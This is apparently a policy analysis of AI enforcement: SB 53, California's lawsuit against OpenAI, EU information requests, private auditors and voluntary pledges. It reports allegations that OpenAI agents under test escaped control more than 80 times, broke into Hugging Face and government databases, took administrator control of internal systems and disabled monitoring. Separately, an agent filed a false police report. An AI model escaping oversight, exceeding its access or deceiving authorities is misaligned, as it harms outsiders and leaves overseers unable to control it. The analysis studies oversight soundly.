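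SB 53's capped penalty deters missing paperwork far better than it deters a rushed release. If an incident report takes $50,000 of staff time, a 5% chance of a $1 million penalty is enough to make filing it worthwhile. But suppose a developer's safety framework requires a safeguard that would delay a new model by two weeks, and the model would add 1% to annual revenue of $70 billion. The delay would cost the developer about $27 million in revenue, far more than the $1 million penalty.

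This calculation leaves out several reasons a company might comply. Twenty violations would bring the maximum penalty to $20 million, although SB 53 doesn't say whether each day of a continuing breach counts separately. A court order can change how a company works in ways that a fine doesn't. Reputation may matter most to a company selling shares. If news of a violation took 0.1% off the value of a company worth $1 trillion, its owners would lose $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum fine for a single violation. Many people also obey laws without doing any such calculation, and some who run AI companies may be among them.

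### The first complaint under SB 53

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors whether AI companies keep their promises, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as its first model with a "high" capability for cyberattacks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI then skipped a step in its own safety framework.

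Fortune reported the dispute that month. The framework calls for special safeguards on some highly capable models in case they misbehave, for example by deceiving their developer or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place before the release. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so if the group was right, OpenAI had broken the law.

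OpenAI denied it and said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI said that indirect tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, and Nathan Calvin of Encode didn't find the wording ambiguous.

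The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action over the release appears to have followed. Officials may have thought the complaint was weak, or they may have investigated it confidentially. The case would have been awkward to bring because a judge would have had to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote for itself, then decide whether a model could work alone for long periods. SB 53 gives the state no right to test that. Even a successful case would have won California at most $1 million per violation.

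Still, the Midas Project made its accusation within days of the release, using only public documents. OpenAI had published a framework before any law required one, but until January 2026 the main consequence of not following it was embarrassment.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard (2026). The Los Angeles Times also dates the subpoena to September, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts it in October. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation, in San Francisco Superior Court.

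Bonta argues in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the break-in should have surprised nobody. OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while training and experimenting. Bonta alleges that the company knew these models could behave destructively and deceptively but still tested them in a flawed environment with too little oversight. He also says OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the break-in, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

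Beyond the Hugging Face hack, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents gained access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, and that they broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level control of critical systems. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

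The complaint also cites a count that OpenAI itself gave Bonta's staff: more than 80 occasions on which agents under test had slipped out of its control. Bonta told the press that Hugging Face was "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound like further attacks on outsiders. IBTimes UK more carefully describes them as cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They might include cases where an agent got out of its test environment but didn't access anyone else's computer.

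No court has tested any of this. The state makes its allegations on "information and belief", the usual legal phrase for claims that a party thinks are true but can't yet prove.

### Why Bonta used older law

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the nuisance law, which lets public officials act against something that harms a whole community. It does not cite SB 53, and IBTimes UK likewise describes only two claims. SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because California courts treat a violation of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If he means its published safety framework, the same facts could support a claim under SB 53.

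Bonta had good reasons to rely on the older laws anyway. SB 53 has no rule on how safely a company must test its models, and the Hugging Face break-in may fall outside the law's narrow definition of an incident. Under SB 53 the attorney general can seek only a fine, while the older laws let him seek penalties and also ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its testing and give up profits from unsafe practices.

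He also doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. To prove a fraudulent practice, he must show that OpenAI's statements about safe testing were likely to deceive the public. On the nuisance claim, the state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* adds that the state accuses OpenAI of disrupting local organisations and services, which connects the harm to California.

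The total penalty under the Unfair Competition Law depends on how a judge counts violations, each of which carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per defendant. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named defendants would together owe at most $400,000, or about three minutes of OpenAI's reported revenue. If a judge instead counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be far larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

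A public nuisance claim is less certain to succeed. California cities and counties used one against lead paint manufacturers in a case that began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment, holding that nuisance law didn't cover making and selling a lawful product. The state may have a stronger case against OpenAI, because the alleged harm came from the company's own tests, not from customers misusing something it had sold. OpenAI can reply that it has since strengthened its safeguards, and that a court shouldn't order it to end a danger it has already dealt with.

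An order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money. In August the company had asked California to make developers monitor their models during training and testing. Bonta now wants a judge to impose a similar requirement on OpenAI alone. If OpenAI sought the rule so that all its competitors would have to slow down, it would gain little from an order that binds only itself.

### The dispute over the subpoenas

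Bonta accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other material already public, plus a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders that described some of the incidents only in general terms. He also claims that the company withheld details of "the full universe of incidents" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

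OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem all the major developers had found in their own models. He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. It had also published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

Both sides could be describing the same conduct. A company can publish a great deal about one break-in and still not answer detailed questions about 80 other events. OpenAI itself supplied the number 80, so its answers can't have been entirely empty. The timing also makes it hard to judge whether the answers were adequate, because Bonta sued less than two and a half months after the start of September, and large companies often take longer than that to find, review and hand over documents. He could have asked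 a court to enforce the subpoenas first. Because he sued instead, no judge has yet ruled on that question.

The claim that OpenAI was singled out is partly right. California has sued only OpenAI, although Anthropic had also disclosed incidents. But TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta had said in September that his office was examining both companies. OpenAI's break-in was also the best documented, and it is reasonable for an attorney general with a limited staff to start with the strongest case.

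### The state's stake in the industry

California had financial reasons to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The newspaper describes this as about 90% of the American total, but also as three times what all other states received together, which would be only 75%. On either figure, the state depends heavily on two companies. According to budget projections, the money helped turn a deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

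The possibility that a company will leave a state can influence officials even if the company never threatens to go. In October 2025, when California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, he listed a commitment to remain in California among the concessions he had won. Officials who count a company's presence as a gain will presumably be more reluctant to do something that might make it want to leave.

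Bonta sued anyway. Voters elect California's attorney general separately from the governor, who has to balance the budget, so the official who brings the cases doesn't have to cover a shortfall if the company moves. That separation may help explain why the state softened SB 53 in 2025 and sued OpenAI a year later. The AI boom has also made the state richer, and the legislature could spend some of the surplus on more lawyers and engineers, although nothing obliges it to.

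### The EU's first information requests

The AI Office in Brussels sent its first information requests to developers in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. Punto Informatico described the inquiry as an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI over that summer's incidents. Published accounts differ on the date and type of the requests.

The type of request determines whether a company can be fined for a bad answer. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, what information the Office wants and by when. A company that ignores a formal request, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, can be fined up to 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for breaking the Act's main duties. Informal questions don't carry this risk. In California, by contrast, an attorney general who is unhappy with the answer to a subpoena must go to court before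 the company faces any consequence.

From there, the way to a fine for unsafe conduct could have five steps:

1. The AI Office reads the answers and may discuss them with the company.
2. If it needs more, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. The Commission can tell the company to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In a serious case it can restrict the model or have the company withdraw it from the EU market.
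4. Before fining the company, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and hear its reply.
5. The company can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission can skip some of these steps, especially if the offence is a refusal to answer. But it must always let the company respond before a fine, and a company with good lawyers can slow that stage. The Commission's case against X, Elon Musk's social network, took 26 months from formal request to fine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission sent the request in October 2023, opened proceedings that December and fined X €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, a fine over the AI requests would come in October 2028.

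Delay can increase the maximum fine when it is set as a share of turnover, because a company that doubles its turnover during an investigation also doubles the largest fine it could face. By then, however, the company may have replaced the model in question several times.

The companies could also argue, as some lawyers have, that the Act doesn't cover models that are still being tested. Their earlier cooperation could also reduce their fines, because the Act requires the Commission to take account of a company's commitments under the Code of Practice when it sets a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, so they could pay less than Meta would for the same breach.

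### Other states, the FTC and private plaintiffs

Most of the other government cases concern what ChatGPT tells its users. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, and named Sam Altman personally and five OpenAI companies as defendants. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state makes ten claims, including negligence, fraud and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings, put getting to market quickly ahead of safety and falsely assured users that the product was safe.

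In October a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI in separate courts, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. Reuters described California's suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks, but said several other attorneys general were investigating them.

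A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC can demand documents, but it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It normally has to obtain an order first and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

Private groups have gone further than any government. On 12 November Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX companies in San Francisco under the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta invoked four days later. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes incidents involving Anthropic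 as well as OpenAI, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs have had to show since 2004 that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. That may be difficult for a group whose complaint is mainly about future catastrophe. But a successful suit could bind five competitors at once, and OpenAI could hardly say that it had been singled out.

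### A company's own words in court

OpenAI's calls for regulation have not obviously protected it from lawsuits, and its public warnings and promises may have made it easier to sue. Bonta argues that the break-in was foreseeable because the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also claims that it misled the public with its assurances about careful testing.

This could make companies more secretive. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, saying it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later its admission of more than 80 losses of control appeared in a lawsuit against it. A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude it is safer not to count such incidents. Legislators could reduce this risk by lowering penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly,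 while keeping them high for those it hides. A general promise of immunity would go too far, because a company could then cause serious harm and escape responsibility by reporting it.

So far, OpenAI has had the most trouble in the United States from old laws that no AI company asked for. SB 53, which OpenAI worked to soften and later praised, has produced one known complaint and no known penalty. With so little enforcement, nobody has yet had a good chance to test whether the company's request for regulation is sincere.

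How OpenAI defends itself could be more informative. It might argue that its testing was reasonable, as any defendant would, or that a company that complies with SB 53 has done all the law requires. With the second argument, OpenAI would be using a statute with a $1 million cap as protection against much larger claims. Whether it asks California to raise the cap or tie it to revenue could also be informative. It requested neither change when it asked for additions to SB 53 in August.

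## Private auditors and voluntary pledges in place of public inspectors

A state that can't afford enough inspectors can make companies hire private auditors. Illinois has required this of frontier developers, Congress is considering it, and California has started to set standards for the firms that might do the audits. Several companies have also promised to let outsiders check them without waiting for a law.

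Legislators like private auditing mainly because it brings in money and skill. An auditing firm can pay an engineer roughly what a developer would, which CAISI and the EU AI Office can't, and the developer pays for the audit. Companies prefer private auditing because they usually choose the auditor, they can keep trade secrets out of government files, and a favourable report may help them in court.

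Even with private auditors, the state needs staff to decide who is fit to audit, to read the reports and to act on the bad ones. The first task alone can be expensive. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the agency that would run California's list of AI auditors expected it to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals CAISI's whole appropriation. The estimate was for an early version of the bill, and auditors' fees would cover some of the cost.

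### Who hires the auditor, and who reads the report

Two California bills on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law on 9 September 2026, the same day OpenAI endorsed them. The table compares them with Illinois's SB 315 and the licensed verifiers in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| | SB 813, California | AB 1405, California | SB 315, Illinois | FRONTIER Act, not passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
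| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The developer, if it wants one | The audited company | The developer, every year from 2028 | The developer, from among licensed verifiers |
| What the auditor may see | Whatever the two sides agree | Whatever the company provides, but the auditor must list any gaps | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions | Unredacted records, staff and systems, on request |
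| Who receives the report | No rule for individual assessments | The audited company | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | The developer and the government at the same time, with a redacted copy for the public |
| What follows a bad report | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic | No duty to act on the findings, but the attorney general can sue if the developer broke its own framework | The developer must state what it will do, and the government can step in if catastrophe is imminent |

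SB 813 is the weakest of the four. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for removing bad ones. No developer has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. A designated organisation must report to the state every year on its methods and funding, but not on what it found at individual companies.

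An earlier draft gave developers a strong reason to volunteer. In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators removed this presumption. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is fairer to injured people, but developers gain little from an audit except a better reputation and some evidence to use in court.

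AB 1405 regulates auditors. From January 2029, they must register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to have such an audit, but the rule would cover any they bought voluntarily. Auditors may not check their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgment. The state can remove auditors who break these rules from the register and refer their cases to the attorney general.

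The limits on auditors taking jobs with clients became looser as the bill progressed. An earlier version, included in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could give a client a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

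Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to have independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, describe any material failures and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor doesn't judge whether the framework is good enough.

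The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also lets the developer decide what to redact before the state sees the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety, but it must describe and justify each kind of redaction. The audit provisions don't give the state a right to read the full report, so it can't easily tell whether the developer has used a redaction to hide a failure. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation.

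The FRONTIER Act combines a similar yearly audit with verifiers who would judge whether the very largest developers' precautions are adequate. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could obtain the full report on request and order an extra assessment at any time, for example to see whether another check reaches the same result.

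After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan was enough. A developer that refused access or failed to reply could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no penalty for a developer that replies on time and then ignores the advice, though the Under Secretary could write rules requiring some corrections. The verifier would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

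The scheme also depends on the Under Secretary's staff. A very large developer would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one with room for a client. If the office had too few staff to process applications, or an administration didn't want verifiers, the requirement would never take effect. Meanwhile, the bill's clause on state laws would displace Illinois's audits.

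### The argument for competing verifiers

Dean Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly to AI, and that the government should instead authorise several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. If one found a better test for deceptive behaviour, the others could copy it without waiting for a legislature. Developers might break antitrust law by sharing safety information directly, but a private body could pass it between them. Ball wants the scheme to be voluntary so that it has to compete with ordinary law, and his proposal includes safeguards to stop the private bodies from competing by lowering their standards.

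Ball wrote the paper as a fellow of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model around the country. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers without writing a single testing method into law. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the same point about flexibility. Ball also has a post at that foundation, so these three endorsements are less independent of each other than they look.

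Flexibility is still a good argument for private verifiers because the models change so fast, but a public agency with the staff and authority could also update its tests without new legislation. The stronger argument is that the government doesn't have that staff now, and private firms might be able to hire them sooner.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the FRONTIER Act, they would be accountable mainly through their licences. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if they had been careless. They could be sued only for deaths or serious injuries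 they caused through wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

Without immunity there might be no verifiers at all, because no small firm could pay for a disaster that did $1 billion of damage, and insurers might refuse to cover it. A cap on damages would keep some pressure on verifiers without making their work impossible. Fathom itself sees another weakness in the bill, and wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

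### The trouble with a paying client

The main objection to private auditing is that an auditor who depends on a client for money has a reason to be lenient. All four measures forbid or restrict financial ties between auditors and developers, and SB 813, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act's rules for its yearly audit expressly forbid making payment depend on the result. But if a developer can hire a different auditor the next year, its current auditor still has a reason to be lenient.

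A verifier with three clients, each paying it $5 million a year, would lose $5 million a year if a critical report drove one away. Leniency would keep that client but put the verifier's licence at risk, and with it the whole $15 million. Counting only one year's fees, leniency would be profitable unless the chance of losing the licence were more than one in three. For a firm with 100 equal clients, a chance of just over one in 100 would be enough to make leniency unprofitable. Only a handful of companies meet the FRONTIER Act's test for very large developers, so no verifier could have many of them as clients.

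The example assumes that the client leaves its auditor after a bad report. A developer might hesitate to do that under the FRONTIER Act, because the Under Secretary would have seen the report and would notice the change. Many auditors also care about doing the job properly. An experiment with factories in India gives unusually clear evidence of how much the payment arrangement matters in practice.

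### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have private firms audit their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, and the auditor sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year trial they ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different system.

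In the new system:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee;
- independent engineers went back to a random fifth of the sites to repeat the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other factories kept the old system, and the researchers secretly checked the auditors' readings there too. The auditors reported that 7% of these factories broke the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot) from their chimneys, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

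Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report wrongly that a factory complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly when a factory wasn't choosing and paying them, so the difference came from the incentives and not just from better auditors. The factories cut their pollution in response by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors.

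This is strong evidence that a client's control over an auditor can ruin an audit. But the trial changed several things at once, so its results can't isolate the effect of random assignment or of central payment. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, and they required the public capacity that private auditing is supposed to save.

Leniency would be harder to prove in an AI audit than in a pollution audit. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the number with a legal limit, while two competent testers could honestly disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. Other differences make AI audits easier to oversee. Illinois developers must publish at least part of each audit, so journalists and competitors can look for mistakes, and there are far fewer companies to check.

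Gujarat's remedy would be quite cheap to copy because there are so few developers. If seven developers each had two assessments a year, repeating a fifth of them would mean about three repeat assessments, which even CAISI could probably manage. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order repeat assessments, but it wouldn't require a random sample, and it would let developers choose their verifiers. Congress could instead have developers pay into a common fund and let the Under Secretary assign verifiers at random. That would require at least two or three qualified firms with no ties to a competitor, and finding them may be the hardest part. The bill would have Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, report every year on whether such a market exists and how independent it is, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

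### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Assigning auditors at random can make them more honest, but it can't help a regulator that no longer understands what they report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees carry out many safety checks on its behalf. It never had enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, and flying became very safe under this system. But two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found serious faults in how the FAA had supervised Boeing.

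Both crashes involved software that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. By then the FAA had handed most of the checking to Boeing. It had delegated about a third of the aircraft's certification plans early in the project and 79 of 91 by late 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in 2019 that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, while around 1,500 Boeing employees worked on the delegated checks.

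Those employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them. The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this, and none told the agency.

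The FAA had the legal power to refuse the aircraft a certificate but didn't use it in time because it didn't know what to ask about. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over the choice of Boeing's representatives, required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and barred them from interfering with the representatives' work.

The comparison somewhat overstates the danger, because an outside verifier for AI should be more independent than a Boeing employee. But it also understates the danger, because the FAA had decades of experience and its own test pilots when it lost track of the 737 MAX, whereas the Under Secretary's office would start with no staff. The office would at first have to learn from the verifiers it was licensing, who would have learned much of what they know from the developers. A few public testers running their own evaluations,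 even on a small scale, would help the office recognise a poor report.

### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

Voluntary pledges leave out even the licensing step. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it has no legal force.

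Amodei's promise 17 days earlier to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic goes further, at least on paper. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Someone who works in the building could notice that engineers had switched off a monitoring system or that agents under test had begun to behave strangely, while a yearly auditor sees what the company has prepared for the visit.

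| | White House accord | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Who has promised | Six companies | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| What they promised | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Continuing access for outsiders, much like an employee's |
| Who could tell if a company broke the promise | Its auditor and board, and perhaps the White House | The evaluators, if they are free to speak |
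| Legal penalty for breaking it | None | None |

Neither promise appears to have led to a published report by early December. That is weak evidence of bad faith, because a first audit can easily take longer than two months, and vetting someone who will see a company's most valuable secrets takes time. The companies may also have done more than they have announced. But the public can't tell a company that is preparing carefully from one that is doing nothing, and still couldn't next year if the auditors' findings stayed private.

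The contract between a developer and its evaluators therefore matters more than the announcement. Evaluators are in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat if they need the company's permission to publish, or if the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors would be more accurate if the evaluators reported to a public body and the company couldn't remove them. No public body yet has the authority to receive such reports and require changes.

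Meta may have signed the accord partly because it is easier to comply with than the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which the company had refused to sign. The Code is much more detailed, and a promise to hire an auditor is much easier to keep than one that specifies what the auditor must examine. Meta may also have had political reasons to treat the White House differently.

### Pledges before law, and pledges instead of it

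In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used public disclosures to score 16 companies on how well they had kept an earlier set of promises, made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company might reasonably keep its security measures secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a zero reflects neglect or just a lack of disclosure.

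Pledges can still make later regulation easier. When California made safety frameworks compulsory, legislators could already see from the voluntary ones that companies were able to produce them. Embedded evaluators could similarly show that outside verification under the FRONTIER Act is practical. If Anthropic and OpenAI work out how an outsider can examine an unreleased model without leaking it, their competitors will find it harder to argue that a legal duty to allow this is impractical. Working as embedded evaluators would also train some of the people verifiers will need to hire.

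Voluntary pledges can also make a law less likely. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model a political process in which people must spend time and money to get a law passed. Companies can then improve their conduct just enough that a campaign for something stricter no longer seems worth the effort. The economists tested this idea on toxic emissions in the American states and found that companies cut emissions more where more people belonged to conservation groups and the threat of regulation was presumably greater. This result is partly reassuring, since emissions fell without anyone having to fund a political fight. But federal law required factories to report those emissions, so people could measure the change. If the public can't see whether a pledge has changed anything, a company can reduce the pressure for a law without improving its conduct.

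The accord fits this second pattern better than the embedded evaluators do. The White House wanted light federal rules, and it can now tell Congress that the largest companies have agreed to audits. Amodei, by contrast, asked governments to make his promise compulsory for everyone. Neither pledge has clearly changed what Congress does. The FRONTIER Act was stuck in committee before the accord, and Trahan's November outline would add to its audit duties.

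A pledge may also have some legal force without a new law. If a company falsely tells customers or investors that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, a state attorney general could sue it for deception, much as California has done over OpenAI's assurances about testing. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises, or to word them so vaguely that nobody could prove they had broken them. To bring such a case, the attorney general would also need enough staff to find out what the auditor had seen.
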